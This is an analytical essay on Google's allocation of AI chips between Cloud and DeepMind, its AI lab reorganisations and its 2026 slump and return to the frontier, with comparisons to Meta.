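In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. A company that needs investors' money to buy chips has more reason to show them quick returns, so this probably strengthens Cloud's case for getting the next batch of chips.

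Even that much money can't relieve a shortage quickly. Pichai said in October that Google plans two to three years ahead, and that the current supply reflected choices made in 2024. Some of DeepMind's difficulties in 2026 may therefore come from a forecast that was too low. Pichai said other companies had made the same mistake, and he thought they would all have preferred to plan for twice as much.

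### The efficient division

In economic theory, a firm should divide a scarce resource so that the last unit is worth the same in every use. If *V*(*x*) is the value a unit creates with *x* chips, and *V′*(*x*) is the value of giving it one more, the best division between Cloud, search and DeepMind satisfies

*V′*(Cloud) = *V′*(search) = *V′*(DeepMind).

If an extra chip were worth more at DeepMind than in Cloud, Google could gain by moving chips from Cloud to DeepMind until an extra chip was worth the same in both.

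Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google has 100,000 chips left after meeting search's needs. Cloud can earn a profit of 10 on each chip, however many it offers customers. DeepMind's first chip is worth 40 to Google, and the value of one more falls by 0.5 with every thousand chips, because researchers run the most promising experiments first. The two values are equal when DeepMind has 60,000 chips, so Cloud should get the other 40,000. If a shortage raises Cloud's profit to 15 per chip, DeepMind should get only 50,000.

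In this example, DeepMind loses 10,000 chips even though nobody at Google has lost faith in research. A shift towards Cloud during a shortage can therefore be efficient, and Cloud's half share of the compute doesn't show whether Google divides it well. How strongly Google's leaders believe in research also affects the split. If they decided that every chip at DeepMind was worth 10 more than they had thought, DeepMind should get 70,000 chips even at the higher price.

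The rule works less well for very large training runs, because their value doesn't rise smoothly with the number of chips. A run with half the planned chips takes about twice as long, and by then a rival may have released something better. For these runs, Google would do better to compare whole projects than to move chips a few at a time.

Somebody also has to know these values and have the power to act on them. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), the economist Jeremy Stein argued that headquarters can do this better than a bank. A bank can refuse a loan, but it can't move money from one borrower's weak project to another's strong one. Headquarters can move money between the company's projects in this way, which Stein called winner-picking. This creates value even if the company as a whole can't raise any more money.

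Stein's model also implies that winner-picking can work better when headquarters oversees a few similar projects. An executive who is too optimistic about all AI models may still rank two training runs correctly, because the same error affects both. Ranking a training run against a contract with a bank is harder, since the executive may misjudge only one of them.

### A certain contract and an uncertain run

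Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Cloud and DeepMind both want the same 10,000 chips for a year. Cloud has a customer ready to sign a contract that will bring in $100 million of profit. DeepMind wants to test a new training method that has a one-in-ten chance of earning $2 billion four years from now. The research has an expected payoff of $200 million. If Google discounts future profits by 10% a year, that payoff is worth about $137 million today, so DeepMind should get the chips. At 20% a year, it is worth only $96 million, so Cloud should get them.

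Google's executives also have to judge whether to trust the researchers' one-in-ten estimate. If they allow for some optimism and assume one in fifteen, the research is worth about $91 million even at the lower discount rate. That is again less than the contract is worth, so they would choose the contract, and the company would lose money if the researchers were right. Even executives who are neither timid nor hostile to research could make this mistake repeatedly, because they can check the terms of a signed contract but have no way to check a researcher's hunch.

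Alphabet is large enough to spread this risk as Arrow described. If Google ran ten such projects and their results were independent, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success. But an executive who approves a single project has a 90% chance of having to explain why the chips earned nothing.

Ashkenazi's description suggests that Google knows about this problem, since it makes room for early experiments whose returns nobody can estimate well. Google also funded Waymo for many years before it was much of a business. But Waymo had its own budget for most of that time, whereas a researcher with an unusual idea about language models has to ask for chips that Google could immediately rent to a customer.

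### Bargaining between divisions

Three years after his paper on winner-picking, Stein described how the process can go wrong. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), written with David Scharfstein, considers division managers who can work on improving their prospects at other firms instead of running their divisions. The chief executive then has to offer them more to stay. Because the chief executive also works for the shareholders and can't freely spend shareholders' cash, the extra reward may be a larger investment budget. Managers of weak divisions give up less useful work when they neglect their divisions, so they bargain more and end up with too large a budget.

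Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales reached a similar result in a different way in *The Cost of Diversity* (2000). In their model, each division can choose the investment that is best for the company or a worse one whose profits the other divisions can't take. Headquarters can't promise in advance how it will divide the profits, so it gives extra resources to weak divisions to make the better investment worthwhile for them. This distortion grows as the divisions become more unequal. Data on diversified American firms from 1980 to 1993 fitted this prediction, and firms with more unequal divisions were worth less.

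Neither model directly supports the complaint that Google Cloud takes chips from research. Both predict that weak divisions get too much, and Cloud has fast-growing profits and more orders than it can fill. By current revenue, DeepMind is the weak division, so the models would predict that it gets too many chips. To use these models against Google, a critic would have to argue that DeepMind is the stronger division and that its revenue doesn't show this yet.

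The bargaining that Scharfstein and Stein describe seems to happen with individual researchers. Anna Goldie told Bloomberg that DeepMind offered her more compute to stay when she was about to leave. If researchers can get chips by threatening to resign, some chips will go to the people with the best outside offers. This isn't necessarily wasteful, because those people may also have the best ideas, but it rewards researchers for looking for other jobs.

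Amit Seru's *Firm Boundaries Matter* (2014) provides better evidence on what happens to research inside a conglomerate, a company that owns several unrelated businesses. Seru compared firms that conglomerates had bought with firms whose planned mergers had fallen through for reasons unrelated to their research. Comparing acquired firms with independent firms in general could mislead, because conglomerates may buy firms that are already running out of ideas. After the mergers, the acquired firms produced fewer patents than the firms whose mergers had fallen through, and other inventors cited those patents less, which suggests that the research was less novel.

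The effect was larger in conglomerates that moved more money between divisions. It came mostly from inventors who stayed and became less productive, and much less from those who left. The acquirers often did more of their research through alliances and joint ventures. Seru also found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their research units control their own budgets. At Google Brain, however, such freedom got in the way of very large training runs.

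DeepMind produced AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Chinchilla after Google bought it, so it clearly avoided the average effect for a long time, possibly because Google left it unusually free. Based on Seru's results, we would expect less novel work from DeepMind since 2023, as Google has taken more control of its compute. However, patents are a poor measure of AI research because labs publish many of their best ideas or keep them secret.

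### Who gives way when chips run short

Andrew Dai, who worked on Gemini before founding the start-up Elorian, told Bloomberg that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months. Some researchers abandoned their work as a result. Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks when the company is training a large model. Dai said that researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might be used in the next version of Gemini.

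Dai left Google over one such problem. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Gemini couldn't tell, and neither could rival models. Dai concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said researchers at top labs are under pressure to join the big training run. Those who join get compute and promotion, and those who don't may get no chips at all.

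These accounts are compatible with Pichai's claim that DeepMind comes first, because DeepMind can have priority for compute while many of its researchers have almost none. Google gives priority to the frontier model, and it can't easily break its contracts with customers. Google Cloud's backlog of signed orders stood at $514 billion in July, according to *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026). When Google has underestimated how many chips it will need, it can most easily take them from DeepMind's smaller projects, which have no customer contracts and aren't part of Gemini.

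Pausing small projects for a large run may still be the right decision. Google released much better models in 2025, and the 2024 run may have helped. But researchers who think they could lose their chips at any time have good reason to choose work they can finish quickly. In Manso's terms, Google would be discouraging exploration without changing anyone's pay.

The shortage may also have affected Gemini. In August 2026, two sources told Reuters that limited capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for areas such as coding (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini until 2024, told Bloomberg that Google was giving too little compute to post-training. Together, these accounts link Google's organisation to its weak coding models, which the argument about promotion did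 not do.

They also suggest that the conflict goes beyond Cloud and DeepMind. Those two units evidently did quarrel over TPUs, since another of Reuters' sources said that senior people in Cloud expected a change of leadership at DeepMind to ease the tensions. But if Gemini's leaders disagreed about how to use the chips they had, more chips from Cloud might have gone to projects other than coding. One source also said that Sergey Brin, who has no executive title, used his influence as a co-founder to push resources towards AI that improves itself. Stein might call that winner-picking, though Brin's influence could equally make the official process less predictable.

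Google declined to comment to Reuters on these claims. It told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing customers' needs with long-term research.

Several former Google researchers told Bloomberg that they had better access to compute as founders. Goldie's company, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million but has only about as much compute as DeepMind had offered her to stay. Goldie and Dai both stressed control over their compute. Goldie no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission", and Dai said that nobody can take away compute that a start-up has paid for. Bloomberg's account doesn't include founders who failed to raise money, who would probably describe their access differently.

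### Chips for Anthropic and Meta

Some of the chips that DeepMind might want go to its competitors. In October 2025 Alphabet told investors that it was working with Anthropic on a deal for a million TPUs, according to TheFly's *Alphabet says seeing AI deliver real results across the company*. Anthropic has since reportedly committed $200 billion over five years to Google's cloud and chips. Meta also rents TPUs.

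Google rents these chips to customers and also sells them as complete systems for other companies' data centres. Rented chips stay in Google's own data centres, and it can use them for something else once the contract ends. It permanently gives up the chips it sells, but doesn't have to provide buildings or electricity for them. Alphabet told investors in April that it would begin delivering these systems and expected most of the revenue in 2027.

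Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of these deals in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a newsletter article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They put direct sales to Anthropic at more than 20% of all TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027. Anthropic also already rents hundreds of thousands of TPUs, and Anthropic and Meta have agreed to rent many hundreds of thousands more. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google has over $150 billion of orders for complete systems, at about $35 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, or a little more than four gigawatts in total.

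Alphabet also owns roughly 14% of Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*, Anthropic's valuation tripled in the second quarter of 2026, and Alphabet recorded an unrealised gain of about $80 billion on its stake. If that gain reflects the whole increase in the stake's value, the stake was worth around $120 billion by the end of the quarter.

### Hedge or lack of conviction?

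Kan and colleagues argue that Google sells chips to its rivals because its leaders don't believe strongly enough in frontier AI. They write that labs that do believe in it try to get as much compute as possible and keep the right to take back any that they rent out. They say Meta and SpaceX have kept that right, while Google has signed long contracts and won't get the chips back for DeepMind.

They also estimate that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, while by the end of 2027 Google will be earning about $200 billion a year from renting AI infrastructure, reselling other companies' models and selling TPUs. They conclude that Google's management has chosen the short-term profit. But Gemini's own revenue probably understates its value to Google, since the models also support the company's much larger search business.

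SemiAnalysis sells its estimates of chip shipments and AI revenue to investors, and the article advertises them repeatedly. The firm therefore benefits from bold, memorable predictions, although it also has a reason to get its chip numbers right. On 7 August Kan and colleagues made their boldest prediction, that Google had zero chance of reaching the frontier again. It proved wrong less than three months later, when Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led the Intelligence Index.

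Their argument that Google lacks conviction doesn't depend on that forecast. Alphabet's enormous spending is weaker evidence against it than it first seems, because a company may buy chips that customers have already promised to pay for. The number of chips Google keeps for training would be a better measure, but Google doesn't publish it.

The alternative view is that selling chips to a rival is a sensible hedge. Suppose a company that kept all its chips for its own model would earn 150 if that model became the leader and 20 if it didn't. If it sold half of them to a rival, it would earn 110 if its model led and 70 if it didn't. Selling is better unless the company thinks its model has more than a 56% chance of leading. Google has led for a small part of the time since November 2025, so with these invented numbers it should sell. An executive with more confidence in the model would refuse,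 and would be right or wrong depending on how the race turned out. The two interpretations are therefore closer than they look, because we would expect a company with moderate conviction to hedge.

Alphabet's stake in Anthropic is a weaker reason to sell it chips than people often assume. The stake gains value when Anthropic does well, whoever supplies the chips, so that gain is mainly a reason to hold the shares. If Google's chips help Anthropic win $100 of business from Gemini, Alphabet gets back only about $14 through its stake. The payment for the chips matters more. If Google earned the 36% operating margin that Cloud reported in the third quarter on Anthropic's $200 billion, its operating profit would be about $72 billion.

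In a normal market, Google would also gain little by refusing to supply Anthropic, which could buy chips elsewhere. During a shortage, it is less certain that Anthropic could do so. Pichai said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027, so a refusal might have slowed Anthropic for a year or two. It would have helped Gemini only if DeepMind knew how to use the extra chips.

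In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, from April 2026, Kurian rejected the idea of a trade-off between research and customers. He said that Google does not see competition with Anthropic as "zero sum". He argued that selling TPUs pays for research, and that larger volumes get Google better terms from its suppliers. He added that outside customers can use chips at night, when Google's own products get fewer queries.

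The argument about volume is good if Anthropic's orders lead Google's suppliers to make more chips, because DeepMind then loses nothing. It is weaker if the suppliers were already at full capacity in 2026, as the shortage suggests they may have been. The argument about night-time use supports renting out spare hours, but not a contract that lasts for years, and DeepMind could use those hours for experiments.

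Kan and colleagues predicted in August that Cloud would grow faster and that Gemini would not recover, because Cloud had won the competition for chips. They were right about Cloud, which grew 103% in the third quarter. But Google released Gemini 4 Argon on the last day of that quarter and Carbon four weeks later. DeepMind was preparing its strongest models in months during Cloud's best quarter, which suggests that the two units were not dividing a fixed supply of chips.

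*Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Kurian called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to that growth, though he said growth was very strong without them. Google was also adding chips fast enough to give both units more. Gemini might have done better with the chips that went to Anthropic, but Google returned to the front for a time while selling more compute to its rivals than ever.

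## Did reorganising its AI labs bring Google back to the front?

Google has reorganised its AI research twice since the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023 it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, and 31 months later Gemini 3 Pro took first place. In August 2026 it replaced the head of the merged lab, and in October Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. These two cases are the closest thing to experiments on whether Google's organisation was holding it back, but they are poor ones because other things changed at the same time. Gemini 4 Carbon also came so soon after the second reorganisation that it is hard to credit the change with much of the result.

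### One lab instead of two

Before the merger, Google paid for two efforts to build large language models. One produced LaMDA and PaLM, and the other, at DeepMind, produced Gopher and Chinchilla. Each effort needed its own chips and engineers. The merged lab, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, built a single family of models, Gemini.

*Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises an interview with Fortune in which Hassabis explained the reasons. The main one was that Google "didn't have enough compute" for two "frontier projects". Hassabis also credited the return of Google's founders, especially Brin, who had "been in the weeds, programming". He said Google had recovered the "shipping culture" of ten to fifteen years earlier, by which he meant taking calculated risks and releasing products quickly.

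We can roughly estimate the benefit of pooling the chips. If two equal labs combine all their chips for one training run, that run has twice the compute. On the curve that OpenAI's researchers fitted around the time of GPT-3, doubling the compute lowers a model's loss by about 3%. If the compute used in the industry's largest runs grows fourfold every year, doubling it is equivalent to a six-month head start. This is a real gain that management can achieve quickly, but Google took more than two and a half years after GPT-4 to reach first place on the Intelligence Index, so pooled chips can explain only part of the recovery. Ending the duplicated work may have helped more, though nobody has measured its effect.

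Brin's return could have mattered because few people at Google would refuse a founder, so he could settle arguments over chips like those that had held Shazeer back at Google Brain.

Hassabis was not a neutral judge of the merger, because it had put him in charge. Between 2022 and 2025, Alphabet also nearly tripled its capital spending, Shazeer came back, and ChatGPT removed much of Google's reason for holding back its chatbots. With that much more money, Google might have caught up even if it had kept its two labs separate. It also needed several attempts after the merger. The first Gemini model came out in December 2023, which Fortune (2025) later called a "tentative debut", and Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, recall a botched launch of an image generator.

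The 2026 slump is a harder test of Hassabis's explanation, because Google fell behind again while it still had one lab, one model family, pooled chips and Brin. The merger may well have been necessary for Google to compete at all, but it wasn't enough to keep Google in front.

### The coding push and the missing model

Google's leaders knew by spring 2026 that Gemini was weak at coding. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported on 21 April that they were anxious about this and were trying to unite some of the company's coding projects "under one banner". Google also assembled a group of engineers, who became known as the "strike team", to improve Gemini's coding. That month Brin told hundreds of DeepMind employees at a town hall to move faster, according to one of Cai's sources for Reuters.

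This is the usual remedy for organisational friction. Leaders choose one goal, put people on it and decide who is responsible. Google failed the first big test of this approach, Gemini 3.5 Pro.

In May Pichai told reporters that people inside Google were already using Gemini 3.5 Pro and that it would "roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here*. In late June Google changed the training data to improve the model's coding, but the results were disappointing, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, which cites a Bloomberg report. Google missed the June date and then another in mid-July. It eventually dropped the model because it fell short of internal goals, according to 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's later reporting. An analyst at Bloomberg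 Intelligence estimated that one training run for a frontier model can cost up to $400 million. That is about 0.2% of Alphabet's planned capital spending for the year, so the delay probably hurt Google more than the expense did.

Many insiders blamed the organisation. Ten current and former employees described competing factions to Bloomberg for its July report, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* describes more specific complaints that decisions involved several layers of stakeholders and that DeepMind, Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams had overlapping coding projects. Four of the seven people Cai interviewed said that bureaucracy made Google release models more slowly than its rivals. They thought the structural problems that first put Google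 behind had never gone away.

Nolan (2026) interviewed three current DeepMind employees and one former employee for the Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One engineer said that in the summer of 2025 Google was busy protecting search and competing with ChatGPT, and "dropped the ball a little bit" on coding. Months passed before anyone noticed, and "then it also becomes political". On this account, the slump began when Google's leaders misjudged what customers would want, and politics then made it worse.

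Google's smaller models also cast some doubt on the complaint about bureaucracy. The company released four Flash models in 106 days that summer (Shao, 2026). If layers of approval were the main obstacle, they should have slowed Flash too. The comparison isn't decisive, because a flagship model involves more stakeholders and needs more chips. But together with the disappointing training data, it suggests that Google held 3.5 Pro back mainly because the model wasn't good enough. Google's spokesperson instead said the company was testing the model with partners and talking to the US government about model testing.

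### The overhaul of August 2026

On 5 August Pichai announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily management and would report to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would be in charge of Gemini, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. Google told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work from the start, left. At a meeting the next day, staff heard that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into corporate Google, according to two of Cai's sources.

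Much of this made official what had already happened. Two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. Five said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Four said he had become the central figure in Gemini after Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect in 2025, while some other DeepMind leaders lost influence. These accounts fit Hassabis's own message, in which he wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while".

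The engineers who spoke to Nolan mostly saw a loss of independence. They said that power was moving from DeepMind's London office to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and one called the overhaul a "small step" in a long trend. Some also described Hassabis as absent. A Google spokesperson rejected both complaints, saying that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's role, the restructuring and staff concerns.

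The experience of IBM and Microsoft, and Seru's findings on conglomerates, give little reason to expect a quick recovery from tighter control. DeepMind also risked losing some of its research freedom. Three of Cai's sources said that people working under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini. If DeepMind follows the same pattern as those other companies, the harm from the overhaul should appear over years, in ideas that nobody at Google pursued. The benefits could come sooner, because one person can settle a dispute faster than a group of project leaders.

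### What could change in 56 days?

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April | Bloomberg reports that Google is uniting coding projects | −106 |
| 5 August | Kavukcuoglu takes over DeepMind | 0 |
| 7 August | SemiAnalysis forecasts that Google will never lead again | 2 |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon | 56 |
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks first | 84 |
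| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon | 105 |

Gemini 4 was under way before the overhaul. Hassabis mentioned its progress in his message of 5 August, and Pichai had told investors in July that it would be a larger advance than the Flash models (黄, 2026, *Gemini 4能追回多少？*). Google must therefore have made the main decisions about Argon's design, and probably done most of its pre-training, while Hassabis was still chief executive.

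A new head of model development also can't explain the difference between July and October, because Kavukcuoglu oversaw Gemini when it led in November 2025, when 3.5 Pro failed and when Carbon came first. It is just as implausible that Google's culture was transformed within eight weeks.

The overhaul could still have helped at the end. After 5 August, Gemini had fewer project leaders who could disagree over resources for coding, and eight weeks is long enough to move people and chips into post-training. Carbon had more time to benefit than Argon and scored nine points higher.

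The overhaul may also have led Google to stop work on 3.5 Pro, freeing engineers and chips for Gemini 4, but it is unclear when Google decided this. Kan and colleagues wrote on 7 August that the company had already cancelled the model without announcing it. Three days later, Nolan quoted a spokesperson who said the model was still in testing. If Kan and colleagues were right, the decision probably came before Kavukcuoglu's promotion, though he may have made it in his old job.

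The clearest change after August was that Google released models faster. Argon was its first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis, and Carbon and Neon followed within seven weeks. A new boss with the final say can speed up releases almost at once. However, the three models could have come out just as quickly under any management if they came from one long training run, with Google releasing better versions as post-training went on.

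April's coding push is a more promising explanation than the August overhaul. It began more than five months before Argon, early enough to affect the training data as well as post-training, and Google improved most noticeably at coding. With Google's own coding tool, Carbon came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and Artificial Analysis remarked on the change because Google had usually done badly there. In November Artificial Analysis scored Neon at 59 on that test, about level with Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 58. But the push had failed to rescue 3.5 Pro. Perhaps the push needed a model that Google had designed for coding from an earlier stage.

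Even this explanation has a statistical problem, because companies usually reorganise when things are going badly. One of Nolan's engineers said that Google's answer to a serious failure is generally "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Suppose one in three of Google's flagship models fails through bad luck, and Google reorganises after each failure. A successful model would then follow two out of three reorganisations, even if none of them did any good. Managers and journalists would remember the reorganisation as the turning point.

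### A forecast of zero

On 7 August, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". Their prediction is more useful than most claims about Google's culture, which come from people who already know the outcome.

Kan and colleagues considered the opposing argument that, since the old leaders were not catching up, new ones might do better by starting afresh, perhaps after buying a smaller lab. They put the chance of this at "basically zero" because they thought the trouble was Google's "extremely bureaucratic, painfully slow, and strategically timid culture", which would remain after a change of leaders. They also pointed to weak conviction, the chips promised to competitors and the departure of leading researchers.

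Carbon ranked first 82 days later. Google had not had time to change its culture, its chip contracts were still in force, and it had not regained the researchers it lost. Either Kan and colleagues exaggerated these problems or a company can lead despite them. Their failed forecast is evidence against the strong claim about culture, and equally against any claim that losing researchers or selling chips to Anthropic had made a lead impossible.

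A related forecast also looks wrong so far. In a July note to clients, Kan and colleagues said Meta and SpaceXAI would probably both pass Google in model quality by the end of 2026. Both were ahead of Google on the Intelligence Index in August, but by 18 November only Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead.

The best defence of the main forecast starts with Carbon's small lead. *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (老编聊科技, 2026) points out that Carbon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, on a version of the index that Artificial Analysis had introduced only the day before. Carbon had the top score on four of the nine tests, but it did not lead in coding or knowledge work, the two areas where business demand was strongest. Anthropic regained first place after about twelve days.

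Google's decision to open Carbon only to selected users is weaker evidence for the forecast. According to 黄, Argon was going through a voluntary US government process for models awaiting release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted strong models. A restricted launch is a good reason to deny that Google led the market, but it is little evidence of whether Google could build the model.

The third part of the defence comes from Google's own staff. On 30 September, the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees found it less impressive in daily work than on benchmarks. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *Google's journey back to the AI frontier*, two people familiar with the model thought Google had tuned it for tests at the expense of usefulness, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". 鲍 adds that one insider found it weak at designing the parts of a website or app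 that people see. Others thought Google had caught up, and an employee who knew how the model was developed told Bloomberg that most people inside Google agreed. Google called the criticism of its coding "inaccurate", which Schoon (2026) also reports in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*.

Argon fell behind GPT-6 Astra when the index changed in October, which is some outside evidence for the complaint. According to 老编聊科技, tests with private data or hidden answers, which are harder to train for, make up 60% of the new version's weight. A model tuned to familiar tests would slip after such a change, but so could any model if the mix of tests changed. Google's own examples favour Argon. In one, the company's engineers used the model to replace 32,000 lines of code in a video decoder, and the result ran 2.7 times as fast as an earlier version.

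None of this makes the forecast right. Bloomberg's sources were talking about Argon, but a different model, Carbon, came first, on the version of the index with the hidden answers.

How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on what counts as a lead. Suppose that on 7 August you thought two views equally likely. The first is that Google's culture had all but shut it out of the lead, leaving it a 2% chance of leading by the end of October. The second is that Google was an ordinary lab having a bad year, with a 25% chance. If Carbon's first place counts, the probability of the first view falls from 50% to 7%. If only models open to everybody count, Google did not lead, and that probability rises to 57%. Kan and colleagues could reasonably have made the weaker claim about culture, that Google would struggle to stay in front, and the record since would support it, but they made a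 stronger claim.

### Reading the culture off the results

Kan and colleagues may have been so certain partly because Google was doing so badly when they wrote. Phil Rosenzweig, a business school professor, described this problem in his 2007 book *The Halo Effect*. Outsiders can't easily see whether a company has a good culture, so they tend to infer it from results they can see, such as sales and share price. People call a company bold and focused when it is winning, then describe much the same behaviour as arrogant or confused when it starts losing. Researchers who use these descriptions to test whether good cultures produce good results will find that they do, because the descriptions were based on the results.

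Rosenzweig drew on a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. Small groups estimated a company's future sales and earnings from its financial data. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. The groups that heard good news remembered themselves as more cohesive, better at communicating and more open to change. Since the feedback was random, their teamwork can't have been better on average.

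Google's press coverage changed in a similar way within nine months. A week after Gemini 3 came out, Bergen and Purnell's Bloomberg article quoted an analyst who called Google "a sleeping giant that is now fully awake". In February Lichtenberg described a corporate renaissance. By August Nolan was writing about DeepMind's "unraveling". Several features of the company that the favourable coverage presented as strengths appear as weaknesses in the later criticism.

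| Feature | While Google was doing well | During the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Chip deals with Anthropic | Reassured investors that Google would not easily lose (Bergen and Purnell) | A sign that Google lacked conviction (Kan and colleagues) |
| 60-hour weeks | Part of Brin's energetic return (Lichtenberg) | A cause of burnout (Nolan) |
| Hassabis as leader | Helped keep important engineers (Bergen and Purnell) | "Known but not seen" (Nolan) |
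| Many products and divisions | More control over the direction of its AI (Bergen and Purnell) | Overlapping projects and too many stakeholders (Business Report) |
| Bringing AI research under tighter control | Pooled talent and chips (Lichtenberg) | Lost autonomy (Nolan) |

Both columns could be partly true, since sixty-hour weeks may help for six months and exhaust people after eighteen months. The journalists also reported details that didn't fit the prevailing mood. Bergen and Purnell noted that Google's cloud business still trailed Microsoft's and Amazon's, and Nolan listed Google's chips and cloud among its strengths even in August. In October, Nolan wrote the item on Google's return to the frontier for Oreskovic's newsletter and included the staff's doubts about Argon. The halo effect influences the explanations much more than the events, such as the missed release dates, which happened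 whatever anyone thought of the culture.

It probably affects insiders too, since Staw's participants were judging their own groups. Hassabis spoke of a new "golden era" of Google while its models were near the top, and anonymous employees spoke of bureaucracy and exhaustion when the models were not. Results may sometimes cause the condition people blame for them. Axios reported that low morale had contributed to Google's slump, but some of its sources said people were burnt out because they felt a step behind their competitors. Google denied that morale was holding its models back, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026).

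Accounts that people gave before they knew the result deserve more weight. Bloomberg described internal politics over coding tools in April, before Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed any dates. Google was already behind in coding, so the report was not free of the halo effect either. But its sources could not have known how the summer would go, so it is better evidence of friction than most of what people said about Google in August.

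## Do other large technology companies show the same pattern?

If Google fell behind because it is a large firm with an old business to protect, other incumbents should have fallen behind too, and by December 2026 they had. The ten highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index on 8 December all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese business report. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had none in the top ten. Google's record looks worse than OpenAI's, but no other incumbent has done as well as Google.

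However, these companies had different goals. Meta wanted the best model, and in September its model came within a few points of the leader's. Microsoft and Apple relied on other companies' models, and Amazon mostly sold them.

### Meta starts again

Until 2025 Meta's main AI models were the Llama family, which anyone could download and run. Meta released Llama 4 in April of that year and announced that one version, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena. But Meta had submitted a variant tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

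Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the results came out, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that they had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had recently left Meta to start his own company, so he may have been glad to criticise it. Even so, his account is more direct evidence of a lab chasing benchmark scores than anything published about Gemini.

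Rational delay can't explain why Llama 4 disappointed people. Meta sells advertisements in social media feeds, which chatbots threaten much less than they threaten search, and it had been giving its models away since 2023. It also had the money and the chips, and it wanted to succeed. The remaining explanations are friction, weak research or bad luck.

Zuckerberg responded by setting up a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer to run the new labs. They recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, some with pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In October Wang cut about 600 jobs from Meta's older AI groups but spared the small team building the main model. He told staff in a memo that "fewer conversations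 will be required to make a decision".

The first result was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026. Kahn's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026) called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's spending. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Life After Llama* reports that it was weak at coding and agentic work, and that Meta presented it as a test of a new design that it would then scale up. It was Meta's first model that outsiders could not download, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama.

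Meta then improved quickly. In early August its best model was seven points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). By 2 September the gap was four points, and only Anthropic had higher-scoring models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) said Meta had reached the frontier. Meta's best version was available only to partners, but its publicly available version was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and cost less per task than any other model with a similar score. Google ranked seventh among labs that week.

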